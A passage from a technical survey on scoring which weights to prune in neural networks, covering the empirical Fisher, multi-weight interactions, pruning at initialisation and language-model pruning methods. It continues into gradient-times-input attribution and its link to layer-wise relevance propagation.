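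Large networks often break the condition by fitting their training data too well. If a classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on every training example, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of that answer is −0.01 and its square is 0.0001. The second derivative is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, or 99 times as large. Kunstner and colleagues show that with squared error, the squared gradients go to zero as the errors do, while the Hessian does not. Hassibi and Stork avoided this problem because they squared the derivatives of the network's output, which stay the same size when the error vanishes.

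Understating every saliency 99-fold would not change their ranking, so a method would still delete the same weights. The ranking becomes less accurate when the network fits some examples better than others, because the worst-fitted examples then dominate the average. Mozer and Smolensky had a similar problem with squared error, where one exceptional case outweighed fifteen ordinary ones.

As a simple remedy, Kunstner and colleagues recommend drawing each label at random from the model's own predictions instead of using the real one. The labels then follow the predicted probabilities, so the average squared gradient estimates the true Fisher information with the same amount of computation. The version with real labels is confusingly called the *empirical Fisher*.

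Theis and colleagues gave a second derivation meant to avoid the matching condition. They measured the damage from pruning by the KL divergence between the original and pruned models' predictions. The Hessian of this divergence at the unpruned model is the true Fisher information. But in the last step they replaced labels drawn from the model with the real ones, so the derivation still depends on the matching condition.

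People still use the method despite these objections. *FedFit* (2026) uses the empirical Fisher in place of the Hessian to predict the loss from pruning networks trained across many devices. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids a separate Fisher calculation by reusing the running average of squared gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps. On VGG-13, pruning with this average did slightly worse than pruning with a properly computed Fisher score and much better than random deletion, which is a weak baseline.

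### Agreement with exact removal

Both papers by Molchanov and colleagues compare their scores with exact removal, mostly by *Spearman correlation*, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The 2016 comparison used the absolute change in loss from removing each feature map. The within-layer columns below give the average correlation inside single layers, and the other columns give the correlation when all the maps in the network are ranked together. "Rescaled" means each layer's scores were divided by their overall size.

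| Network and images | Weight size, within layers | Optimal Brain Damage, within layers | First-order, within layers | Optimal Brain Damage, all layers | First-order, all layers | First-order, all layers, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
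| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

The first-order score is the best of the three within layers for the four networks retrained on flowers or birds. Across layers it is nearly useless until rescaled, but Optimal Brain Damage does not need rescaling. On ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, the first-order score is no longer the best. Across layers, Optimal Brain Damage reaches 0.72, plain weight size without rescaling reaches 0.67, and the rescaled first-order score reaches 0.55.

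Agreement also varied with depth. In VGG-16 trained on birds, the correlation was 0.95 in the first layer, fell to 0.54 in the eighth, and was 0.77 in the last. The network's average training loss was only 0.0046, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 99.5% for the right answer. At a loss this low, squared gradients greatly understate the curvature, but the closely related absolute score still ranked the feature maps fairly well.

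When they pruned this network step by step with retraining, the first-order score gave the highest accuracy at nearly every size, with Optimal Brain Damage slightly behind. In their implementation, Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long to compute as the first-order score, though they said a better implementation might take only 50% longer.

The 2019 paper first counts how many units each method could remove from LeNet, a small network, without retraining before the training loss reached a fixed limit. Exact removal did best, closely followed by the second-order and first-order scores. Weight size did no better than chance. On ResNet-18, the first-order score from gates after batch normalisation had a correlation of 0.924 across all layers, against 0.957 for the second-order score, 0.901 for Optimal Brain Damage and 0.861 for weight size.

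Optimal Brain Damage then pruned ResNet-18 badly despite its good correlation. Molchanov and colleagues had squared its values for the comparison but kept the signs for pruning, as the original method prescribes. Some of the diagonal second derivatives were negative, which cannot happen at a true minimum, so the method first pruned the feature maps whose removal was predicted to lower the loss. This made the network unstable.

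For the larger ImageNet networks, they report a Spearman correlation above 93% across all layers, with gates placed after batch normalisation. The table also gives the *Pearson correlation*, which measures how close the relationship between the scores and the exact effects is to a straight line.

| Network | Spearman, within layers | Spearman, all layers | Pearson, all layers | Weight size, Spearman, all layers | 2016 score, Spearman, all layers |
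|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.870 | 0.965 | 0.925 | 0.587 | 0.287 |
| VGG-11 | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.798 | 0.812 | 0.968 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.849 | 0.932 | 0.967 | 0.300 | 0.472 |

Part of the agreement across all layers comes from differences between layers, which are easier to get right. Within a single layer of ResNet-101 or DenseNet-201, the ranking is noticeably less accurate. A score that was always ten times too small would still have a perfect Pearson correlation, so the Pearson figures for those two networks don't support Molchanov and colleagues' conclusion that they could almost exactly predict the change in loss for every neuron. The exact effects were also squared, which hides their signs and lets a few neurons with large effects dominate the result.

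The ranking was good enough for pruning. Using it to prune ResNet-101 removed 30% of the parameters and 40% of the computation, and accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points. In a smaller test on ResNet-20 with retraining, exact removal and its approximations performed almost equally well. At the heavier of two pruning levels, accuracy was 89.7% with exact removal, 89.8% with both the first-order score and Optimal Brain Damage, 71.5% with random removal, and 62.0% with weight size.

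### Gradients that do not vanish

In *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs*, Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2019) found that training usually does not end at a minimum, contrary to the assumption behind the work above. They built 396 pruning scores by combining components of published ones and tested them on five convolutional networks. Gradients of zero were rare, and with some approximations of the Hessian, adding the first-order term to the second-order one improved pruning significantly.

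Other measurements agree, at least for large networks. Zhang, Li and colleagues found in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (2022) that the weights of an ImageNet classifier and a language model never settled where the gradient is zero, even though the loss levelled off. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that the full gradient shrank during training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and for the language model BERT, but hardly shrank for GPT-2 and grew on ImageNet.

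Even at perfect convergence, the gradient of the loss would often be nonzero, because many training recipes add a penalty of ½λw² for each weight to keep the weights small. At a minimum of the loss plus the penalty, the gradient of the loss alone is −λw. The first-order estimate of the change in loss from deleting the weight is then λw², which is positive, and ranking weights by it is the same as ranking them by magnitude.

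When the average gradient is small but not zero, the signed first-order term carries some information, and researchers disagree about whether to use it. Theis and colleagues found that including it made their pruning worse. *WoodFisher* (2020) adds it to the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula for networks that have not finished training. On a partly trained digit classifier, this version did much better than pruning by weight size or by a diagonal Fisher score. However, it also used off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, so the first-order term may not be the reason for the improvement.

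How the terms are combined may explain some of the disagreement. Theis and colleagues describe adding the signed term to the estimated loss, so a negative value makes a part look safer to remove. One of the scores that worked consistently well for Persand and colleagues adds the first- and second-order terms over a feature map and takes the absolute value of the total. They also found that a plain sum of signed values ranked feature maps poorly. Every alternative that removed the sign did better, and the sum of squares did slightly better than the rest on average.

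Squaring on each example keeps both kinds of information, since

average of (gw)² = (average of gw)² + variance of gw

The first part is the square of the ordinary first-order estimate, and the variance is a proxy for the curvature when the model fits well. But the sum doesn't show whether removing a weight would help on every example or hurt on every example. *Task-Aware Hybrid QUBO Optimization for Structured Neural Network Pruning* (2026) therefore uses both a first-order score and a squared-gradient score, on the grounds that the signed gradients of a well-trained network may cancel even for a filter that matters on every image.

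## Removing many weights at once

Most pruning methods score each weight as if it were the only one being removed, then remove thousands or millions of weights together. The sum of the scores predicts the joint effect, but this prediction gets less accurate as more weights are removed.

Removing many weights at once moves the network farther from its original weights than removing one. Deleting a single weight of 0.1 moves it a distance of 0.1 in weight space, while deleting 10,000 such weights moves it √10,000 times as far, a distance of 10. A Taylor expansion approximates the loss near the original weights, and the pruned network may be too far from them for the approximation to hold.

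Summing the first-order estimates for individual weights also leaves out interactions between them. Each pair of deleted weights has its own Hessian term, hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ, in the Taylor expansion. The sum omits 45 of these terms when ten weights are deleted and about 50 million when 10,000 are deleted.

### Two small examples

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the function f = x₁x₂ equals 6. Its derivative is 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so the first-order estimate for removing either one is −6. Both estimates are exact because f is linear in each variable. But they add up to −12, while removing both variables changes f by only −6. The sum leaves out the interaction term, which is 1 × (−2) × (−3) = 6.

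Weights on the same path through a network, such as one leading into a unit and one leading out of it, overlap in the same way.

The sum of the individual estimates can also be too small. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the function f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) equals 1. Since x₁ + x₂ is above the cap of 1, both derivatives are zero, and so are both estimates. Each estimate is exact, because removing either variable alone leaves f at 1. But removing both lowers f to 0. The second derivatives are also zero there, so adding the Hessian term doesn't correct the error. Even a method that ranked variables by the exact effect of removing each one would score both removals as having no effect.

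### The range of Optimal Brain Damage's predictions

Le Cun and colleagues tested such a sum by adding up the saliencies of the deleted parameters and plotting the total alongside the actual loss of their digit-reading network. The two curves agreed well until about 800 of the 2,578 parameters had been deleted. After that, the actual loss rose above the prediction.

They gave two reasons. The off-diagonal terms of the Hessian become disproportionately important as the number of deleted parameters grows, and terms beyond the quadratic matter more once the larger parameters are deleted too. Each off-diagonal term involves a pair of parameters, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parameters. Deleting 800 parameters involves about 320,000 pairs, while deleting 1,500 involves about 1.1 million.

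"Good agreement" is also a loose standard because the plot shows the loss in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which a 25% difference is only about 1 decibel.

### Scoring again after each round

The usual remedy is to delete some weights, recompute the gradients in the smaller network, and rescore the remaining weights. In the first example, removing x₁ makes the derivative for x₂ zero, so the new estimate for removing x₂ is 0 and the total is −6, which is correct.

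In the second example, removing x₁ leaves a sum of exactly 1, at the kink, where the derivative is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. If x₂ had been 0.9, the sum would have dropped below the cap, where the derivative is 1, and the new estimate for removing x₂ would correctly be a drop of 0.9 in the output.

Re-estimating the scores after each round accounts for interactions between weights deleted in different rounds, but not between weights deleted in the same round. With ten equal rounds, about nine-tenths of the pairs of deleted weights fall in different rounds. Each weight still goes from its full value to zero in one step, regardless of the number of rounds.

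Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, measured how much this helps. They trained a digit classifier with about 260,000 weights and two larger networks, VGG11 and PreActResNet18, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They then deleted 98.85% of the digit classifier's weights and 95.6% of the weights in each of the others. They did this in 1 to 140 rounds, without any training in between. They compared four scores, where g is the gradient of the average loss and h is an approximate second derivative that cannot be negative:

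weight size: w²

Optimal Brain Damage: ½hw²

linear: |gw|

quadratic: |−gw + ½hw²|

The linear and quadratic scores keep the gradient term because the first round of deletions moves the network away from any minimum reached in training. Both scores average over examples before taking the absolute value, unlike the 2016 score of Molchanov and colleagues, so positive and negative values can still cancel.

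Pruning over more rounds greatly reduced the change in loss for all three scores that use derivatives. Deleting many weights in early rounds and fewer in later ones also helped. Deleting the same number each round took roughly ten times as many rounds to match this result. Laurent and colleagues found that the decreasing schedule kept the displacement more even from round to round, which avoids very long steps.

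Laurent and colleagues also tried to shorten the steps directly by adding a penalty of ½λw² to each score, which favors deleting small weights. If λ is very large, the penalty dominates the score and the method becomes pruning by weight size. The penalty helped mainly on CIFAR-10, where they suggest the steps were still long with 140 rounds. VGG11 has 9.7 million weights, so it lost about 66,000 per round on average, compared with fewer than 2,000 for the digit classifier.

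The first three rows below give the change in training loss right after 140 rounds of pruning, with the best penalty for each score. The last three give the percentage-point rise in the error rate on held-out images after fine-tuning, with the best settings for that measure.

| Network and measure | Weight size | Optimal Brain Damage | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, loss | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
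| VGG11, loss | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| PreActResNet18, loss | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Digit classifier, error after fine-tuning | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| VGG11, error after fine-tuning | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| PreActResNet18, error after fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

These changes in loss are large, since a classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. Before fine-tuning, pruning PreActResNet18 by weight size raised its error rate by 74 percentage points, while pruning by the linear score raised it by 27. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, the gap between the linear and quadratic scores is smaller than the variation across five runs. The linear score is therefore the better choice, because it needs no second derivatives.

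### A lower loss does not ensure a better network

Fine-tuning erased most of these differences. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the advantage in training loss over pruning by weight size disappeared after one pass through the training data. Across all of Laurent and colleagues' runs, the rank correlation between the change in loss right after pruning and the final error rate was 0.67 for the digit classifier, but only 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for PreActResNet18. Other fine-tuning settings gave similar results.

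The choice of weights still matters. Random deletion left the digit classifier with a 47% error rate after fine-tuning, and the two CIFAR-10 networks could not learn again. A score apparently has to leave the network trainable, but among scores that do, a smaller rise in loss poorly predicts the final result.

Le Cun and colleagues had already seen a mismatch between loss and accuracy. In an earlier digit-recognition network with 10,000 parameters, the saliencies showed that several large groups of parameters were expendable, and the researchers removed the whole second-to-last layer. The training loss rose tenfold and the test loss rose by 50%, but the network misclassified fewer test digits.

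### Pruning before training

If later training matters more than the loss right after pruning, it may be possible to choose the weights before training starts. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) does this with one batch of about 100 images. It puts a gate on every connection of a freshly initialised network and scores each connection by the absolute value of the loss's derivative with respect to its gate, which is |gw|. It keeps the connections with the highest scores, deletes the rest at once, and trains what is left. The average gradient is far from zero before training, so the problem with converged networks doesn't arise.

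Mozer and Smolensky looked for units whose removal would do the least harm. Lee and colleagues instead look for connections that influence the loss in either direction, hypothesizing that the network needs them to learn.

Their method removed 99% of the 431,000 parameters of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier. After training, the pruned network had an error rate of 1.1%, compared with 0.9% for the full network. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-style network with 97% of its parameters removed had an error rate of 8.0%, compared with 8.3% for the full network.

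The scores depend heavily on the random starting weights. Lee and colleagues removed 90% of the weights of a recurrent network that reads an image row by row. The trained network's error rate was about 48% when they scored the connections using starting weights with a fixed spread, and 1.8% when they scaled those weights to keep the signal's variance steady between layers. They used the same kind of starting weights for training in both cases, so the difference came from the scores.

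Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*, argue that there is little reason to preserve an untrained network's loss, since it is no better than chance. They also argue that SNIP scores each weight in isolation, although removing other weights can greatly change that weight's gradient. When they used SNIP to prune 99% of a network's weights, it tended to remove nearly all of those in one layer, which blocked the signal to the rest of the network.

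Their alternative, GraSP, is meant to preserve the network's ability to learn. A small step of gradient descent lowers the loss at a rate of gᵀg, the squared length of the gradient. The derivative of gᵀg with respect to the weights is 2Hg, where H is the Hessian, so deleting weight i changes gᵀg by −2wᵢ(Hg)ᵢ to first order. GraSP drops the factor of 2, which does not affect the ranking, and deletes the weights with the highest scores. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) explains that removing these weights should strengthen the gradient or weaken it least. Standard software can compute Hg without building H.

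GraSP is also a first-order estimate, but of the change in the gradient's squared length instead of the change in the loss. The Hessian in the formula accounts for how deleting one weight changes the gradients of the others. But the score is still linear in the change to the weights, so the estimated effect of deleting many weights is the sum of the estimated effects of deleting each one, as in SNIP.

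Wang and colleagues compared GraSP and SNIP on ImageNet with ResNet-50, which is 75.7% accurate without pruning. With 60% of the weights removed, both pruned networks were about 74% accurate. With 80% removed, accuracy was 72.1% for GraSP and 69.7% for SNIP. The difference was larger with 90% removed, when accuracy was 68.1% for GraSP and 62.0% for SNIP.

*FGGP* (Zhu, Bezek and Goksel, 2024) reports that neither method does as well on CIFAR-10 as pruning gradually during training. Its gradual method first selects the half of the weights with the smallest gradients, then deletes the smallest weights within that half. Small gradients keep the first-order term small, and small weights also shrink the second-order term. The method scores the weights repeatedly as the network changes, so it doesn't rely on estimates from the starting weights.

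Recent results for SNIP depend on how much it removes. In *DADP*'s experiments, SNIP was slightly less accurate than pruning by weight size on VGG-16 with 90% of the weights removed (84.7% against 85.6%), but more accurate on ResNet-18 with 99% removed (71.4% against 66.4%). This evidence is weak because each figure comes from one run, and the unpruned ResNet-18 reached only 76.1%, while Laurent and colleagues' similar network was about 95% accurate on the same kind of images.

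### First-order scores in language models

Retraining a large language model takes so much computation that researchers often do little or none after pruning. The immediate damage therefore matters more than it did for Laurent and colleagues' image classifiers. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

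Ma, Fang and Wang (2023), in *LLM-Pruner*, used first-order scores to remove whole attention heads and units. They first grouped weights that depend on each other, such as those leading into and out of a unit, because deleting only part of a group makes the rest useless, as in the x₁x₂ example. Removing 20% of LLaMA-7B in whole groups raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 12.62 to 19.09. Pruning each weight matrix by its own scores instead raised it to 68,378.

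They calculated the scores from ten passages of 128 tokens each. They argued that the gradient term would not vanish, because the passages did not come from the model's training data. But the average gradient would probably be nonzero even if the passages had come from that data, because ten are too few for the gradients to cancel.

Ma and colleagues tried two first-order scores. The *element* score sums |gw| over individual weights. The *vector* score sums the signed products gw within each structure, then takes the absolute value. The accuracies below are averages over multiple-choice tests, before any fine-tuning.

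| Method | LLaMA-7B, 20% removed, perplexity | LLaMA-7B, 20% removed, accuracy | ChatGLM-6B, 10% removed, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 12.62 | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Weight size | 582.41 | 42.7% | 42.4% |
| Random | 27.51 | 52.7% | 45.2% |
| Vector score | 22.28 | 53.3% | 46.2% |
| Element score | 19.09 | 56.7% | 36.5% |

The element score did better than the vector score on LLaMA-7B but worse than random choice on ChatGLM-6B, and Ma and colleagues do not explain why. The vector score did slightly better than random choice on both models. Removing 50% of LLaMA-7B caused a large drop in accuracy with all of their scores.

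Adding up the scores within a group also counts the same path more than once. Ma and colleagues tried using only the score of the last structure in each group, since deleting that structure erases everything the group computed. This avoids the double count but did not clearly improve the ranking. In a separate test, it gave slightly higher accuracy on three question-answering tasks than adding up the scores, but nearly doubled the perplexity, from 66 to 130.

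First-order scores also take a lot of memory. LLM-Pruner, for example, has to store a gradient for every weight. Later methods described in *TriSP* (2026) instead calculate the scores from LoRA matrices, small add-ons trained to fine-tune a model with less compute. One of these methods, LoRAPrune, can prune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

### Adding interactions at scale

In a language model, the Hessian's block for a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs would have about 280 trillion entries. *The LLM Surgeon* (van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by treating each layer separately and approximating its block with two matrices of 17 million entries each. These describe how the layer's inputs vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The approximation assumes that inputs and gradients are independent. It also relies on the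 empirical Fisher, so the objections of Kunstner and colleagues apply.

The method still scores each row and column separately because there are too many combinations to score. Once it has chosen which to delete, it calculates a single joint adjustment to the remaining weights, much as Optimal Brain Surgeon does for one weight. It then re-estimates the curvature and repeats the process, taking 40 rounds to remove half the weights.

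The table gives the perplexity of Llama-2-7B after pruning whole rows and columns of its weight matrices. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 5.12. All three versions use the same kind of curvature estimate and the same rounds, but differ in how they adjust the remaining weights.

| Adjustment | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.48 | 9.14 | 15.43 | 46.64 |
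| Within rows and columns | 5.43 | 7.29 | 10.85 | 25.62 |
| Within and between rows and columns | 5.25 | 6.18 | 7.83 | 15.38 |

The full adjustment makes little difference when 10% of the weights are removed, but it reduces perplexity by two-thirds when half are removed. This is consistent with the growth in the number of pairs of removed weights, but it does not prove that better predictions of the damage cause the improvement, because the adjustment also repairs some of the damage.

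Curvature estimates can fail abruptly without adjustments or repeated rounds. In one test, van der Ouderaa and colleagues used them to choose individual weights to delete from OPT-2.7B, another language model, in a single round. Removing 10% of the weights gave a perplexity of 12.09, slightly better than the original 12.47. Removing 20% gave 130,220, while removing the smallest 20% of weights instead gave 13.18.

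LLM Surgeon's formulas also assume that the gradient is zero, which is unlikely to hold once a round of deletions has moved the weights. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues therefore offer an optional first-order correction. Between rounds, they briefly fine-tune the model with LoRA to bring it closer to a minimum, then merge the changes into its weights. They do not add the gradient term to the scores.

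The correction helped only the smallest model, OPT-125m, where it lowered perplexity from 49.78 to 36.50 with half the weights removed. Some of this gain came from ordinary fine-tuning, since LoRA also lowered the unpruned model's perplexity, from 27.65 to 23.35. Relative to these unpruned baselines, pruning multiplied perplexity by 1.8 without the correction and by 1.6 with it. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues suspect that larger models overfit the small amount of text used for pruning.

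### Scores without a gradient through the whole network

Wanda and SparseGPT, two standard pruning methods for language models, are designed to preserve the output of each layer and do not use the gradient of the model's loss. As *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes them, Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the activations that reach it, while SparseGPT uses second derivatives to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the others.

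A layer's weighted sum is linear, which makes this problem much easier. Deleting a weight w with input a changes the sum by −wa, so the average squared change is w² times the average of a². Wanda's score ranks weights in the same order, and for a single weight there is no approximation error. The squared error is exactly quadratic in the weights, no matter how many are removed. Wanda omits the interaction between weights whose inputs vary together, which SparseGPT includes.

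The perplexities of LLaMA-2-7B in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) show when this matters:

| Individual weights removed | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.92 | 7.00 |
| 60% | 10.79 | 10.20 |
| 70% | 77.08 | 27.77 |
| 80% | 2,226 | 119.4 |

When 50% of the weights are removed, the simple score does as well as SparseGPT's, which includes interactions between weights. At 70%, SparseGPT gives much lower perplexity on LLaMA-2-7B and on the five other models in the comparison. But at 70% both pruned versions of LLaMA-2-7B are much worse than the original, so SparseGPT's advantage may have little practical value without further training.

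An error in one layer's output may affect the model's loss far more than an equal error in another's, so preserving every layer's output is not the same as preserving the loss. LLM Surgeon accounts for this by using gradients of the loss. In tests by its developers, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, removing half the individual weights of Llama-2-7B gave a perplexity of 6.08 with LLM Surgeon and 6.51 with SparseGPT. Wanda and SparseGPT are simpler and easier to run on very large models, and *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports results for both on Llama 3.1 405B.

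Researchers disagree about whether gradients of the loss are useful for pruning language models. *LLM-BIP* (2024) rejects them as unreliable because they are small in well-trained models. Instead, it uses only forward passes to estimate how pruning changes the output of each Transformer block. *Beyond Size* (2023) combines gradients with activation sizes to choose which individual weights to prune.

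The most negative result is in *PALS* (Jamshidi and Shvets, 2026), which removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B. It used the first-order score only to decide how much of each layer to prune, between 45% and 55%, and used Wanda to choose the weights within each layer. Perplexity was 38.61, compared with 24.37 with random shares for each layer and 12.92 with equal shares. Setting the shares by a score based on unusually large activations gave 10.96. The authors suggest that a layer's gradient may be small because the layer has finished learning, not because it is unimportant, and that gradients may be a poor guide to the effect of removing half the weights.

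This result may be unreliable. The figures for the first-order and random allocations come from single runs. The perplexity when Wanda prunes every layer equally is nearly twice the 6.92 that *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* reports for the same model and share of weights removed. The formula printed in *PALS* also prunes layers more if their importance score is higher, although the text describes the opposite. If the experiment followed the printed formula, an accurate first-order score should do worse than random allocation.

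Wanda++ is a compromise that uses gradients calculated within one Transformer block at a time. According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, it improves on Wanda's perplexity by up to 32% and prunes a 7-billion-parameter model in under ten minutes on one GPU. Wanda++ also adjusts the weights in each block to reduce the change in the block's output, so the improvement does not come from the gradient scores alone.

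## Gradient times input as an explanation of one prediction

A pruning score has to hold for every input, because a deleted weight stays deleted. An explanation of one prediction considers a single input and the removal of its features, such as the pixels of a photograph. Training brings the average gradient of the loss with respect to the weights close to zero, but that is not an obstacle here, because the explanation uses the gradient of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to the pixels of one photograph, which training does not bring close to zero.

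### A linear model around one image

If a class score S were a linear function of the image I,

S(I) = w·I + b

the size of each weight in w would show how much the matching pixel matters. A deep network's score is far from linear, so Simonyan and colleagues used its first-order Taylor expansion around the image at hand, I₀. The formula looks the same, but w is now the gradient at I₀ and differs from image to image. They worked with the raw class score instead of the probability, because the probability of "dog" can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

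Simonyan and colleagues expected the brightest pixels in the saliency map to lie on the object, and they used them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background, then used a segmentation program to assign the remaining pixels to one or the other. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winning entry failed on 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on class labels, without object positions. Their result is good evidence that large gradients tend to fall on or near the object, but it does not test whether the gradient predicts the effect of removing a pixel.

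The intercept b contains that prediction. Since the tangent must match the true score at I₀, b equals S(I₀) − w·I₀, and so

w·I₀ = S(I₀) − b

Here b is the score that the linear model predicts for an image of all zeros, so the left side is the estimated drop in the score when every pixel is set to zero. Each pixel's share of that drop is gradient times input, the product that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed. Below, a feature's *contribution* means this product. A contribution of 3 means that setting the feature to zero would lower the output by an estimated 3.

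Sensitivity and contribution serve different purposes. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments. An investor deciding where to put another dollar should compare their sensitivities, the return on each extra dollar, but should compare their contributions to learn which one produced most of the final capital.

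Shrikumar and colleagues also recommended multiplying the gradient by the input because it made heatmaps look much better than the plain gradient did. This is weak evidence, since the multiplication makes the image's own features visible in the heatmap. Ancona and colleagues note that nobody had established how much of the extra sharpness came from the image. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, describe the multiplication as a filter that does not depend on the model.

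### What zero means for a pixel

A feature with the value zero always gets a contribution of zero, whatever its gradient. If zero means black, no black pixel gets credit, even if the network identifies a panda by its black ears. This is consistent, because the formula estimates the effect of setting a pixel to black, which changes nothing if the pixel is already black. But most people want to know which pixels the network relied on, and the formula doesn't measure that.

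Many networks, however, receive images with the average subtracted, so an input of zero means average brightness. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on such images. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the average is 0.4, and a pixel's gradient is 5.

| Pixel | Contribution, zero means black | Contribution, zero means average |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | −2 |
| Average (0.4) | 2 | 0 |
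| White (1) | 5 | 3 |

A change to the first layer's biases can compensate for the subtraction, so the two columns can describe networks that have the same outputs and gradients for every photograph but different contributions. Rescaling the pixels does not change the contributions, because doubling every value halves every gradient.

DNA sequences raise a similar problem. Shrikumar and colleagues gave their network four inputs for each position, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. Setting the 1 to 0 leaves a position with no letter, which never occurs in training. They therefore took the four first-layer weights at each position, subtracted their average from each, and adjusted the bias to keep the outputs for real DNA the same. An all-zero position then acted like an average of the four letters.

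A wrong baseline can also distort the results of exact removal. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built networks by hand so that they knew which pixels mattered. One network counted pixels of certain colours on a dark grey background. When they removed pixels one at a time by painting them black, the measured effects did not meet their threshold for identifying the relevant pixels, but the effects did meet it when they painted the pixels the same grey as the background.

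### Why the contributions can sum exactly to the output

In one important class of networks, the contributions add up to the output with no error. These networks consist of ReLUs and weighted sums without biases, the constants that a layer usually adds to its sums. Multiply the whole input by a positive number k. Every weighted sum in the first layer is then k times as large. A ReLU passes this factor on, because max(0, kz) = k max(0, z), and so does every later layer. Therefore

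f(kx) = k f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to k gives ∇f(kx)·x on the left, by the chain rule, and f(x) on the right. At k = 1,

∇f(x)·x = f(x)

The left side is the sum of the contributions. The proof only needs the gradient to exist at x, which means no ReLU has an input of exactly zero. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives essentially the same argument.

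Such a network outputs 0 for an input of all zeros, so the sum is also the exact drop in output from removing every feature at once. First-order estimates usually get worse as the change to the input grows, but this one stays exact because scaling the whole image toward zero scales all the weighted sums in proportion. No ReLU switches on or off along the way, so the output falls in a straight line.

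Biases break the proof, because they do not shrink with the image. Take f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) at x = 3. The output is 5, but the gradient is 2 and the contribution is 6. Srinivas and Fleuret account for the difference by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so the proof applies:

f(x) = ∇ₓf·x + ∇_b f·b

In the example, the bias term is 1 × (−1) = −1, and adding it to the input terms gives the output, 6 − 1 = 5. Srinivas and Fleuret call the input terms and bias terms together the *full gradient*. Batch normalisation also counts as a bias, because it subtracts a stored average from each feature map. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these hidden biases are often much larger than the ordinary ones, so in many image networks the pixel contributions alone may sum to a value far from the output.

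They also prove that no map with one number per pixel can fully fix this if the map depends only on the linear function that the network computes around the image. A linear function of 1,000 pixels has 1,000 slopes and an intercept, and the map has no number for the intercept. The full gradient avoids the problem by scoring units inside the network as well as pixels.

To make an image, Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values of the pixel contributions and of the bias terms in each convolutional layer, rescale them, and add them up, so the values no longer sum exactly to the network's output. Dropping the signs helped when they tested which pixels of ImageNet photographs could be blacked out with little effect, but it hurt when they erased pixels to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, which requires knowing which pixels count for the 8 and which count against the 3.

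### When relevance propagation gives the same numbers

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, looks like a different method altogether. It starts with the output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it backward, layer by layer. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them added to its weighted sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwⱼᵢ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j, and zⱼ is the weighted sum including the bias. The ε-LRP variant adds a tiny number ε to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

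No gradient appears in the rule, but in a ReLU network the result is gradient times input. Suppose the relevance of unit j is its activation times its gradient, aⱼ × ∂f/∂aⱼ. This is true at the output, where the gradient is 1. If the ReLU is on, aⱼ equals zⱼ and the two cancel, which leaves

Rᵢ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wⱼᵢ ∂f/∂aⱼ

By the chain rule, the sum is the gradient for unit i, so the relevance of unit i is also its activation times its gradient. If the ReLU is off, the relevance and the gradient passing through it are both zero. Repeating this step down to the input completes the proof.

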